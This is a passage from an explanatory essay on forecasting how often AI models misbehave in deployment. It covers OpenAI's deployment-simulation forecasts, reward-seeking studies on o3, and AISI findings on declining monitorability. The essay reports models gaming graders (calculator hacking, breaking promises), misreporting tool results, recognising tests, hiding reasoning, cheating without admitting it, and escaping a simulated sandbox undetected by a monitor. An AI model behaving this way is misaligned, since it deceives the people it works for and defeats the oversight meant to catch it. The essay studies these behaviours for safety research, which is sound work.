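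Angell and colleagues then tested whether the estimates carry over to new queries. They had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each. Rewording a request could change its elicitation probability by several orders of magnitude. They randomly assigned 30% of the resulting 7,725 queries to an evaluation set and the rest to a deployment set. The evaluation set gave good predictions of the chance that at least one of a given number of deployment queries would exceed a given level of risk.

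This test is easier than the one Jones and colleagues set themselves. The deployment set was only a little over twice the size of the evaluation set, and with a random split, nearly every request probably had rewordings in both. Angell and colleagues also used the observed distribution of probabilities directly, without extending a line beyond it. If no evaluation query exceeds a given level, their formula gives a zero chance that a deployment query will exceed it. Their work improves the points to which a line might be fitted, but gives little evidence of how far that line can be extended. It also requires access to the model's weights, which outsiders don't have for most leading models.

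*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often two newer models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, produce extremely long, wasteful responses, without needing the models' weights. The researchers take the prompts that drew the more extreme responses in a first batch, search for similar prompts that do at least as badly, and repeat. If each of three rounds keeps the worst tenth, for example, the final group represents 0.1% of the original prompts. As few as 200 queries were enough for an estimate. But the prompts come from an artificial distribution built from another model's vocabulary, and the results varied substantially with the choice of that model. Eshra and colleagues therefore say that their probabilities are for comparing models under the same conditions, not for estimating how common the behavior is in real use.

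### When the line bends

Anthropic compares its forecasts to measuring a lake's temperature at a few shallow depths and predicting how cold it is further down. That prediction can be wrong in summer, when many lakes have a layer where the temperature drops abruptly, and the forecasts could fail in a similar way.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, looked for such breaks in real user prompts. They measured the chance that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word for 85,601 prompts marked as toxic in a public dataset of chatbot conversations. For eleven open models, they used random test sets of 44 prompts to forecast the highest such chance in larger sets. The typical forecast was too low at some deployment sizes for every model. At the deployment size with the worst forecast, the true probability was 5 to 246 times the forecast, depending on the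 model. Larger models were no more predictable than smaller ones.

Forty-four prompts is a very small test, and picking each model's worst size makes the errors look larger than they would at a size chosen in advance. A related analysis of one of the models used deployment sets ten times the size of the test sets. The average forecast was too low when based on 1,000 prompts but too high when based on 5,000 or 25,000. So the method doesn't always underestimate on real prompts, but developers can't count on it to err on the side of caution, as it tended to in the Anthropic experiments.

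Schwarzer and Niekum trace the errors partly to chance and partly to two assumptions. The first is that the line stays straight up to the size of the deployment, but even a bell curve, which belongs to the Gumbel type, bends away from the line. The second is that the test includes the kinds of query that will produce the worst behavior in deployment. If one prompt in 100 million makes a model likely to comply with a request it should refuse, a test of a million prompts will probably contain none of these, while a deployment of ten billion will contain about a hundred. If the model's behavior on ordinary prompts gives no information about its behavior on the rare kind, no formula applied to the ordinary prompts can predict the rare failures.

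Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the formula, by training it until forecasts from small samples are accurate. In a game where a small model had to keep a password secret, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and also made leaks much rarer. But the training requires a large set of prompts like those in the deployment, including rare ones. They also warn that a model trained against a risk score may learn to lower the score without becoming safer, for example by leaking the password later in its reply.

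### More of the same

Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and deployment queries come from the same distribution. They say they did not study shifts between the two, which may occur as attackers adapt to a model and ordinary users find new uses for it. They hope that past queries will often be representative of future ones.

Later evidence gives reason for caution. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) found that the topics, wording and grammar of large text collections shift systematically over time, and that models do best on text from close to the period of their training data. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) compared real prompts across periods, regions and groups of users in 192 settings. Even moderate shifts came with large drops in performance, averaging 73%. The study measured how well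 models follow instructions, so it shows that real use changes enough to matter, but not whether misbehavior rises with it.

The worst query is especially sensitive to changes in the mix of queries. Schwarzer and Niekum proved that two distributions of queries can be nearly identical by common statistical measures and still differ by any amount in their worst cases. If two queries in every billion are of a new and much more dangerous kind, they would barely affect a comparison of overall traffic but could determine the worst failure in a billion queries. In one version of the password game, Schwarzer and Niekum drew the test prompts from the mildest type of attack and the deployment prompts from the others. The typical forecast error rose from a factor of about 60 to about 5,000, and the forecast was too low in 67 of 70 cases.

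The distance of the extrapolation matters even without a shift. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts over at most about three orders of magnitude, and suggest that reaching billions of queries would take only slightly more extrapolation. But going from 1,000 test queries to a billion spans six orders of magnitude, twice as many as they checked, and a rare kind of query has many more chances to appear among a billion queries.

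Within these limits, the method answers part of the skeptics' challenge. It gives an estimate for queries that nobody has tried, and a larger sample can prove that estimate wrong. It can also cover some variation in the scaffold, as the experiment with 100,000 system prompts shows, if testers can draw the variations at random from the set they care about. It does not cover a new tool that gives a model access to a company's bank account if none of the sampled scaffolds had such a tool. Nor does it cover a real opportunity to take over if none of them offered one. A model that behaves well until it has that opportunity may produce no near misses from which to extrapolate.

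A new model changes the elicitation probability of every query. Once the model exists, its developer can repeat the test and fit a new line, but the old model's line is no reason to expect the same slope or starting point.

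## OpenAI's forecasts of the next model's misbehavior

A developer that has to test a new model afresh can still reuse queries that people sent to the old one and count the new model's failures before release. Eleven OpenAI researchers tested this method, called deployment simulation, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. The previous model's traffic provides the denominator for the new model's failure rate.

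### Replaying old conversations

The method has five steps.

1. The researchers draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. They keep each conversation up to that message and discard the rest.
2. The new model writes the next reply, in an environment built to resemble the real product.
3. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehavior that nobody was tracking.
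4. The researchers add any new kinds to their list, fix the instructions for the AI graders that label each kind, and count. The share of replies with a given label is the forecast for that kind.
5. After release, the same graders label a sample of the new model's real conversations. The researchers check whether their list missed anything important, whether each rate moved in the predicted direction, and how close each forecast came.

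The last step makes the forecasts testable, but it happens only if OpenAI releases the model. If an alarming forecast leads the company to hold a model back or retrain it, nobody finds out whether the forecast was right.

Let X be the new model, Y the old one, and h a conversation up to the user's latest message. D with a subscript is the mix of conversations that people have with each model. The forecast and the outcome are then

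forecast = Σₕ D_Y(h) · m(h; X, S_test)

outcome = Σₕ D_X(h) · m(h; X, S_real)

Both lines use the same model, which is the main advantage over assuming that the new model will behave like the old one. The forecast can go wrong if people talk to the new model differently, so that D_X differs from D_Y, or if the test environment differs from the real scaffold. It can also be off by chance when a misbehavior is rare.

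Each simulation covers a single reply, so it leaves out how a user and the new model would adapt to each other over several turns. The researchers tried simulating more turns in preliminary experiments and saw no meaningful improvement.

### What the researchers predicted, and when

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each were with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, in the "Thinking" versions that reason in writing before they answer. All came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The study excluded business accounts, employees, conversations with attached files, and traffic from outside software that calls the models directly, so its rates cover only part of what people do with these models.

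The graders tracked 20 categories. Eleven covered harmful content, such as hate, sexual material, help with violent crime, and replies that reinforce a user's delusions. The other nine mostly covered dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's results or falsely claiming to have finished a task.

Only the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were blind. The researchers registered a first set publicly on March 6, 2026, before the model's release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on April 20, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective, so when the researchers designed the method, they could have known how those models had behaved.

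The researchers compared the simulation with two simpler forecasts. One used the previous model's rates unchanged. The other used Challenging Prompts, an existing OpenAI test built from real conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. Its scores are not rates of real misbehavior, so the researchers converted them by fitting a line for each category to the test scores and real rates of three earlier models. They could do this for only nine of the harmful-content categories.

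### Better on large changes, no better overall

Across 60 combinations of category and model, the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, where 1 would be a perfect straight line. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports a typical error of a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate were 10 per 100,000, the forecast would typically be about 7 or 15. The largest errors were roughly ten times as big.

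The 0.91 correlation is less impressive than it looks, because some kinds of misbehavior are a hundred times as common as others in every model, and any forecast that gets this ordering right will score well. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation calculated from the published rates is about 0.88 for the simulation and about 0.87 for a forecast that repeats GPT-5.2's rates.

The value of the simulation lies in predicting changes. The table gives six of the 20 categories, in cases per 100,000 replies.

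| Misbehavior | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Stating as fact what its reasoning says is untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

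The first row shows the study's best result. GPT-5.4 misreported its tools about three times as often as GPT-5.2, and the simulation predicted the new rate to within 5%, which no one could have done from GPT-5.2's record alone.

Among harmful-content categories whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases (92%), compared with seven (54%) for the older Challenging Prompts test. Three of the six Challenging Prompts misses were ties on extremist content, where no model had failed the test, so it gave no prediction. Without those ties, the simulation was correct in nine of ten cases and Challenging Prompts in seven of ten. That lead is small, and most of these cases come from the retrospective forecasts.

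The researchers had also predicted that the simulation would beat "same rate as last time" across all 20 categories, but the results did not support this. The simulation did better in 11 categories, but its average score was slightly worse, with a p-value of 0.66 (below 0.05 is the usual standard for a clear result). The scoring rule penalizes a forecast more the less probable it made the observed number of cases, and common misbehaviors affect the average most. The error on false statements of fact almost exactly canceled the large gain from the first row of the table, and calculator hacking accounts for most of the remaining deficit.

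The blind forecasts had at first looked better than this. After seeing the outcomes, the researchers found that they had entered GPT-5.2's rate of false statements as 74 per 100,000 when it was 267.7, which made the "same rate as last time" forecast look worse than it was. They also found a mistake in the Challenging Prompts estimates, and fixing it raised the p-value for the simulation's lead over Challenging Prompts from 0.006 to 0.047. They write that 0.047, although below 0.05, should not count as confirmation because they made the correction after seeing the outcomes.

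The simulation beat the "same rate as last time" forecast in eight of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the nine where it changed less. Nobody knows before release which categories will change that much. Choosing them afterwards also biases the comparison against the simpler forecast, which is wrong by at least a factor of 1.5 in every category chosen. A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know how far to trust all 20 forecasts.

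### Calculator hacking

The worst forecasting error concerned a behavior that first appeared in GPT-5.1. The model would use its web browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. OpenAI classifies this as reward hacking, and it was the only significant new kind of misbehavior that the researchers know of in these models' ChatGPT traffic. The researchers later ran their automated audit on a simulated release of GPT-5.1 and found this behavior, so the method would have revealed it before the actual release.

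The forecast for this habit in GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Chance cannot explain a gap of that size, because 200,000 replies should contain about 70 cases at the actual rate and only three or four at the forecast rate. GPT-5.2's rate was 11.0, so the forecast implied a large drop, but the rate instead roughly tripled. Predicting no change from GPT-5.2 would have been wrong by a factor of only about three.

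To find the cause, the researchers ran GPT-5.4 again after its release, this time on GPT-5.4's own conversations. With an arrow pointing from the model to the source of the conversations, the error splits into two parts:

r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4→5.4)] × [r(5.4→5.4) / r(5.4)]

In the first bracket, the model and test environment stay the same and only the conversations differ. In the second, the model and kind of conversation stay the same and only the environment differs. The two errors can have opposite signs and partly cancel.

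Changes in the conversations mattered less than the researchers had expected. With a perfect test environment, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5, so the unfaithful environment must account for at least a factor of eight in the error for calculator hacking. The researchers suspect the main problem was that the software they used to generate the simulated replies differed from the software that serves ChatGPT, and they say they have since fixed this.

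This is strong evidence that scaffolds affect a model's behavior. In the same kind of conversation, the same model showed a habit at least eight times as often in the real product as in an imitation that its developer had built to be realistic. The difference arose without a new tool or a new kind of user. Researchers who argue that tests of a model don't transfer to new scaffolds can cite this result.

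The rate may still have been possible to forecast. Engineers can make a test environment more faithful, and they can check it before release by running the old model on its own conversations and comparing the result with the known rate. If the simulation shows a much lower rate of calculator hacking for GPT-5.2 than the model really had, its forecast for GPT-5.4 is also suspect.

Actual misbehavior rates varied from week to week even while the same model was in use. For the typical category, this variation was larger than the change from one model to the next, though the biggest changes came with new models. OpenAI also updated its instructions to the models during these periods, so the weekly variation may reflect those updates as well as changes in what people asked. The researchers sampled conversations from a long period and now think the most recent ones might have given better forecasts.

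### Whether a model can tell

Unlike written scenarios, old conversations also don't look like tests, so evaluation awareness should distort the results less. That distortion varies between models, so testers have no standard correction for it. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the LessWrong user peralice (2026) added one line to a task that tempts models to cheat, telling them the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating fell from 34% of runs to 7%, while its predecessor's fell only from 57% to 53%, though peralice calls these results very tentative.

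Recognizing a test can also go along with worse behavior. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings and restrictions during long tasks. All six did worse in safety tests than in comparable real situations. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured shifted its score substantially. Correct and incorrect descriptions of the test's objective shifted the score in opposite directions.

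The deployment simulation study measured GPT-5.2's recognition of tests in three ways. First, a separate copy of the model read a whole conversation and judged whether it was real use or a test. Second, a monitor searched the model's written reasoning for statements that it was undergoing an alignment test. The third measure was "metagaming", meaning any reasoning about how the model was being overseen.

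| Measure | Traditional tests | Real traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Judged to be a test | 98.9–100% | 5.4% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) | 0.018% |
| Reasoning about oversight | 0.84–76% | 0.12% |

In simulated conversations, GPT-5.2 detected signs of a test 5.1% of the time, almost the same rate as in real traffic. On all three measures, the simulated rate was within a factor of 2.6 of the real one. The clues that identified traditional tests were mostly obvious, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file named "solution.py". When the model misclassified real use as a test, the user was often trying out its abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

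These figures come from GPT-5.2 continuing its own conversations. In a real forecast, a new model continues conversations in which an older model wrote the earlier replies. A new model good at recognizing its own style might notice that it did not write those replies, and the published comparison does not test for this.

### Agents whose tools have to be faked

A chat reply needs little besides the conversation, but a coding agent may call tools hundreds of times in one task, and each result depends on files, servers and network connections that have changed since the original run. Recreating those conditions exactly is often impossible. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is supposed to predict, such as leaking confidential data.

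The researchers tried to solve this with about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent, when it ran on GPT-5.4. They replayed the final part of each task with GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had not yet released. Another copy of GPT-5.4 simulated the tools by generating a result for each call. The researchers gave this simulator the original run, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool calls and their results, and read-only access to network services. The original run was especially useful for reproducing unexpected failures, such as a brief service outage, which matter because they often prompt misbehavior. But it helps less when the new model takes a different path from the old one.

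OpenAI then showed a judge, also based on GPT-5.4, a real ending and a simulated one, and asked which was real. When the simulator had none of the extra help, the judge mistook the simulated ending for the real one 11.6% of the time. When the simulator had all of it, the judge did so 49.5% of the time, almost the 50% expected from guessing. A more capable judge or the model under test might still find differences.

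When the researchers ran GPT-5.4 in this environment, it misbehaved at rates close to those in real use, roughly within the margin of error. So the environment passed the check that the ChatGPT simulation had failed for calculator hacking, and the coding experiment shows that simulated tools can be realistic. The researchers also forecast that in most categories GPT-5.5 would misbehave more often than GPT-5.4 had. But *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* does not compare those forecasts with what GPT-5.5 did after its release, so the evidence that forecasts are accurate still comes from chat.

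### A version for outsiders

Only OpenAI can replay its private conversations, so outsiders must trust its sampling and its graders. In a companion post, OpenAI acknowledges that the most informative evidence about frontier models often depends on data that only their developers hold. The researchers therefore repeated the forecasts with WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. WildChat's users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for agreeing to have their conversations published.

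OpenAI took 100,000 public chats and had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each rewrite the last reply. Forecasts of misbehavior rates based on these chats were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private data. The forecasts from public chats also correctly predicted which of two models would do better in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%.

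Outsiders usually can't see a model's full reasoning either. When the graders worked without it, the average error on the dishonesty categories rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, but this difference could be due to chance.

The size of these errors matters more to the dispute about denominators than the loss of accuracy does. The WildChat users were writing to much weaker models, two or three years before GPT-5.4 came out, yet estimates from their conversations were within a factor of three for most rates. People's use of chatbots has changed, but old conversations still help predict how models will behave in new ones. WildChat came from users of OpenAI's models, though, and the researchers say it is unclear whether it would work as well for other companies' models.

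### Failures that the graders cannot see

OpenAI says its experiments can't be expected to measure behaviors that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure at that rate would still happen about 5,000 times per billion messages. Forecasting rarer behaviors would require either oversampling risky conversations and then correcting for the oversampling, or extrapolating from near misses as Jones and colleagues do.

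Finding new kinds of misbehavior takes more cases than measuring known ones. The researchers assumed that their audit would detect any new kind that appeared at least ten times in about 700,000 conversations. They calculated that a misbehavior would need a rate of at least about 3 per 100,000 replies to reliably appear that often. The audit of GPT-5.4's real traffic found nothing new, which suggests that no new kind was that common. But the assumption about the audit's sensitivity rests on one success, the detection of calculator hacking, which was fairly common.

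A harder problem is that some graders rely on what a model writes in its reasoning. The category for false statements of fact covers only cases where the reasoning indicates that the statement is untrue. Suppose, with invented figures, that one model makes 300 such statements per 100,000 replies, and its reasoning indicates every time that the statement is untrue. Its successor makes just as many false statements, but its reasoning indicates this for only 100. The simulation would forecast 100, the graders would find 100 after release, and the forecast would look perfect, although the successor would be no more honest than the earlier model. Checking a forecast with the same graders can't reveal cases that both counts miss.

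The researchers judged that models' reasoning still generally revealed such intentions, but warned that this might change. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI had found that its reasoning models struggled to control what they wrote in their reasoning, even when told that someone was monitoring them. But in November, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by another group of OpenAI researchers, concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as developers scale them up.

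The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reached a similar conclusion from its own pre-release tests of models. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published on December 2, reports that several of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add that some are weakening faster than they expected.

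The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing down any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with a previous best of about six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when instructed to, although they still had difficulty doing so over tens of thousands of words. AISI gave no figure for how often models do this in ordinary use, so these results show an ability rather than a rate.

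AISI also found that judging a model by its actions alone is becoming less reliable. It told models to break out of simulated sandboxes, closed environments that restrict what a program can reach, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with under 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. When AISI tested a version of the model with its safeguards switched off, the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex actions.

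In a separate study of cheating on tasks, AISI found that every model it tested tried to cheat, often without mentioning it in its reasoning, and that models did not reliably admit it when asked. In such cases, deployment simulation could still supply the right conversations to test, but it would undercount failures.

### Where old traffic runs out

The OpenAI researchers warn that their results are not evidence of "robustness to any step-changes in model affordances". GPT-5 through GPT-5.4 were similar products with similar tools and similar uses. A new tool, a new type of customer or much greater independence for the model could create situations that the old conversations don't contain, and the overlap condition would then fail.

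After a new model built to work on its own for long periods caused incidents inside OpenAI, the company paused its internal use and built new tests from the failures it had observed. OpenAI wrote that a test is most useful when it matches both the mix and the length of real runs. Records of an older model that worked for shorter periods would probably contain few runs of the right length, so the company learned about some of these failures when they happened during internal use.

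The claim that no meaningful denominator exists for future models is therefore too broad. GPT-5.4 was a future model when its developers first simulated its release, and people went on to use it much as they had used GPT-5.2. The blind forecasts came within a factor of two of the real rate in 15 of the 20 categories. Repeating GPT-5.2's rates would have done so in 13. This second result is even harder to reconcile with the claim, because it shows that a chatbot's previous rates can be a useful guide to the next version's without any simulation.

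Skeptics can fairly ask for such forecasts whenever a warning concerns common failures in a familiar product. The forecasts can also be publicly shown to be wrong, as the one for calculator hacking was. But accurate forecasts of lying about tools and producing hateful content are little evidence that OpenAI can forecast an act that no past user gave a model the means to commit. If OpenAI gave its next model control of a power grid, the company could still run all five steps and publish a rate, but the denominator would be conversations in which the model had no grid to control.

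## Predicting misbehavior from how a model is trained

A model's training might show how it would run a power grid, which old conversations can't. Developers train a model by adjusting it in response to examples or scores. A good theory of how those adjustments produce a behavior could predict what a model will do before anyone builds it. Researchers can test such a theory now by training a model and checking whether the behavior appears. Deming wanted this kind of subject knowledge to fill the gap left by sampling, and skeptics demand similar predictions about earlier systems.

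Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) announced that the organization, which had specialized in testing models for scheming, would now prioritize studying how scheming arises. The reason it gave was that no one can predict what the next generation of models will do from tests of today's models.

Much of this work concerns reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts many tasks, an automated grader scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. According to *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, a pattern of thought becomes more common to the extent that it leads to behavior that gets the pattern selected. One such pattern is working out what the grader rewards and doing it. This can raise scores on almost any task, so the theory suggests that more RL will produce more of it.

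### When the grader and the developer disagree

This prediction is hard to test because a model that tries to please its grader behaves just like one that tries to do what its developers want, as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) distinguished the two by changing what models believed about the grader.

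Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI had a language model write thousands of fake memos, news articles and style guides. In one set, OpenAI's grader prefers one style of Python code and users prefer another. The other set swaps the preferences. They trained one copy of a model on each set and gave both copies the same coding tasks. Either style produces working code, so a model that changes its style when the grader's preference changes is probably following the grader. In early trials, the documents described only one party's preference, which didn't work because models inferred that everyone else wanted the same thing.

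Let f be a feature of the code, G the grader and D the party that disagrees with it. R(G_f, D_¬f) is the share of answers with feature f from the copy taught that G wants f and D does not. R(G_¬f, D_f) is the share from the other copy. The measure of reward-seeking is

Δ_f = logit R(G_f, D_¬f) − logit R(G_¬f, D_f)

where logit R is log[R / (1 − R)], the logarithm of the odds. A positive value means that the model sides with the grader. The researchers used odds because a feature that already appears in 98% of answers has little room to rise in percentage points.

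They first tried the method on versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, that they had trained to please either the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. In nearly every comparison, the method correctly identified which party a version had been trained to please. The exception was the version trained to please users, which leaned slightly toward the grader in three of four sets of tasks, perhaps because the original model already did.

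Højmark and colleagues then took four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of one RL run that aimed to improve its abilities and included no safety training. They trained 36 copies of each version, one for every combination of three code features, six pairs of parties and two directions of disagreement. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, copies of later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and even EU law, which the researchers included as a control. In pairs without the grader, the tendency to side with one party over the other changed much less. The trend was clear in two of the four main evaluations and mixed in the other two.

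Another experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but could then complete its task only by breaking that promise. The fake documents described either a grader that rewards finishing the task and leaders who want honesty, or a grader that rewards honesty and leaders who want the task finished.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise, grader rewards finishing | Broke its promise, grader rewards honesty | Ratio of the odds |
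|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | about 2 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | about 68 |

Before it was given any fake documents, the late version had broken its promise at close to the 87% rate. Teaching it that the grader rewards honesty caused the large change. It then mostly kept its promise, even though the same documents described OpenAI's leaders as preferring a finished task. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, gave a similar pattern.

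Like the blackmail rates, these percentages come from a scenario that researchers wrote, so they don't measure how often people using o3 would encounter a broken promise. In that scenario, the late version's honesty depended heavily on what it had learned about the grader.

### A sample of one training run

Højmark and colleagues calculate a probability of 1.000, to three decimal places, that the average gap in favor of the grader rose between the earliest and latest versions. That probability applies to these versions on these tasks. The relevant population for predicting the next model is training runs, and the sample contains only one. Using 144 copies makes the estimate for that run more precise but doesn't increase the number of runs.

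Many things besides the amount of RL change over a run. Later versions are more capable, for example, and might absorb the fake documents better or reason for longer and so recall more of them. The researchers examined these explanations and found that none adequately accounted for the results. But with only one run, we can't tell whether the trend would hold for different tasks, a different grader or a different starting model. OpenAI also observed that, by the end of capabilities-focused RL, models reasoned elaborately about oversight. This second measure supports the finding, but its examples come from the same line of o3 models.

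Training runs can produce different models even when almost everything about the runs is the same. Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, trained one small model 60 times on the same prompts in the same order. One run produced a model that claimed humanlike feelings, another a Party loyalist, and another a model that gave itself full marks. These models set their own rewards, so their behavior could probably vary more than o3's could under a fixed grader. Still, the result is a reason to repeat a training run before generalizing from its outcome.

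Højmark and colleagues did find that sensitivity to the grader also rose in two models that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests. With that training, the average shift toward the grader's preferred style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. These increases differ greatly in size, and training that deliberately encourages cheating is also a poor guide to how large the effect would be in ordinary training.

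The researchers expect future models to seek reward more, because developers are using more RL and models are getting better at understanding their situation. A developer could test this prediction by applying the method to saved versions of models from several new training runs. A flat or falling trend in reward seeking would count against the prediction, but the developer would need to check that the models hadn't recognized the test. In one of the researchers' examples, GPT-5.5 interpreted a conflict between the grader and the user as a test and sided with the user.

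### Why a trait spreads

A trend over one training run shows that a trait became more common, but a forecast for a different run needs an explanation of why. In December 2026, Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research introduced Trait Selection Decomposition in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*. They checked this mathematical framework for measuring the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common against several RL setups. They present these measurements as a shared basis for comparing and testing arguments about such changes, which are now mostly verbal.

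The Price equation, which biologists use to describe evolution, shows how such a calculation can work. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026), a separate paper, applies it to RL. In its general form, the equation is

s̄′ − s̄ = Cov(w, s) / w̄ + E[w · Δs] / w̄

Here s is a response's score for some trait, such as 1 if it breaks a promise and 0 if it doesn't. The average scores before and after an update are s̄ and s̄′. The weight w is how much the update favors a response, and w̄ is the average weight. In the simplest case, each response's new probability is its old one multiplied by w/w̄. Cov(w, s) is the covariance, which is positive if the favored responses tend to have more of the trait. Δs is any change in a response's score, and E means the average over responses. If the list of possible responses is fixed, Δs is zero and only the covariance term remains.

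A trait can therefore spread without being rewarded itself if it tends to accompany something that is. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* demonstrates this in a simple simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible actions for each. The reward depended only on the quality of an action, yet traits that tended to accompany high-quality actions became more common, and those that tended to accompany poor ones became rarer.

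Suppose, with invented figures, that each update gives responses with a trait 1.1 times the weight of other responses, which multiplies the odds of the trait by 1.1. A trait that starts in 1% of responses reaches half of them after about 48 updates, and one that starts in one response per million gets there after about 145. A trait that is absent at the start never spreads. A test of 100,000 responses would probably miss the one-in-a-million trait, so a clean test of the starting model doesn't rule out the trait becoming common after training. In practice, though, the grader can reward only responses that the model produces, so a trait that rare might never get its first reward.

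Once someone has measured every term, the equation is true by definition, so it can't predict the next training run by itself. To make a prediction, researchers also need an assumption about which responses future training will favor.

*Physics of RL* predicts from a mathematical toy model that more varied RL makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. A trick that works in only one environment gets reinforced only there, while a general strategy can be reinforced in every environment. An invented example shows how strong this effect could be. Each environment has its own trick, which starts in 1% of responses, and a general strategy starts in one per million. Every update multiplies the relative weight of whatever works in that environment by 1.1, and the general strategy's gains carry over fully to the other environments. Training lasts 200 updates in total.

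| Environments | Updates in each | Responses using the local trick | Responses using the general strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 99.99% | 0.01% |
| 2 | 100 | 42% | 58% |
| 10 | 20 | under 0.1% | 99% |

In the toy model too, reward-seeking could start out rarer and still win if training was varied enough. Each tenfold drop in its starting probability required multiplying the variety by about the same factor.

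Both examples depend on transfer. If learning to please the grader in one environment didn't make a model more likely to do so in others, the general strategy would lose its advantage. According to a comment on *Physics of RL*, that advantage depends on how well reward-seeking transfers relative to how easily a model can learn the local skills.

The o3 run doesn't test the prediction about variety, because Højmark and colleagues compared stages of one run rather than more and less varied training. A direct test would train copies of one model with the same total computing, some on a few kinds of task and others on many, and repeat each condition several times. The result would count against the prediction if the more varied training produced no more reward-seeking even though separate measurements showed that the strategy did transfer. Without those measurements, researchers could explain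 any failed prediction by supposing afterwards that transfer had been weak.

Like reward-seeking, doing what the user asked for works across environments. If the grader always rewards what the user wanted, both strategies score equally well, so selection by reward favors neither. Reward-seeking gains an advantage when graders make mistakes that a model can exploit. The prediction about variety therefore implies a shift toward general strategies, but whether the resulting strategy is a bad one depends on the graders and on the model's starting tendencies.

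### Reading the training data before using it

Developers also train models without a grader, by fine-tuning them on example answers. Examples with a narrow flaw can cause surprisingly broad misbehavior, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) tried to predict this misbehavior from the examples before training. Each forecast gives the probability that fine-tuning a particular model on a particular dataset will increase one kind of failure, such as deception or flattery. Their benchmark has over 5,000 such cases, drawn from 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of failure.

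To find out what happened in each case, Chen and colleagues wrote 200 multiple-choice questions for every kind of failure, each with one misaligned answer. In one question about flattery, a user wants to put all their savings into high-risk investments, and the misaligned answer praises the idea. The model answered every question 20 times before fine-tuning and 20 times after. They compared the two results question by question, so that differences in difficulty didn't obscure the effect, and counted an increase in misaligned answers only if its p-value was below 0.05.

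That requirement is too easy to meet on its own, because with 200 questions a rise of only half a percentage point can pass it. Fine-tuning on harmless material can also shift a model's answers a little. Chen and colleagues therefore fine-tuned each model on six harmless datasets, in subjects such as astronomy and music theory, and set a minimum increase:

τ = μ̂ + K · σ̂

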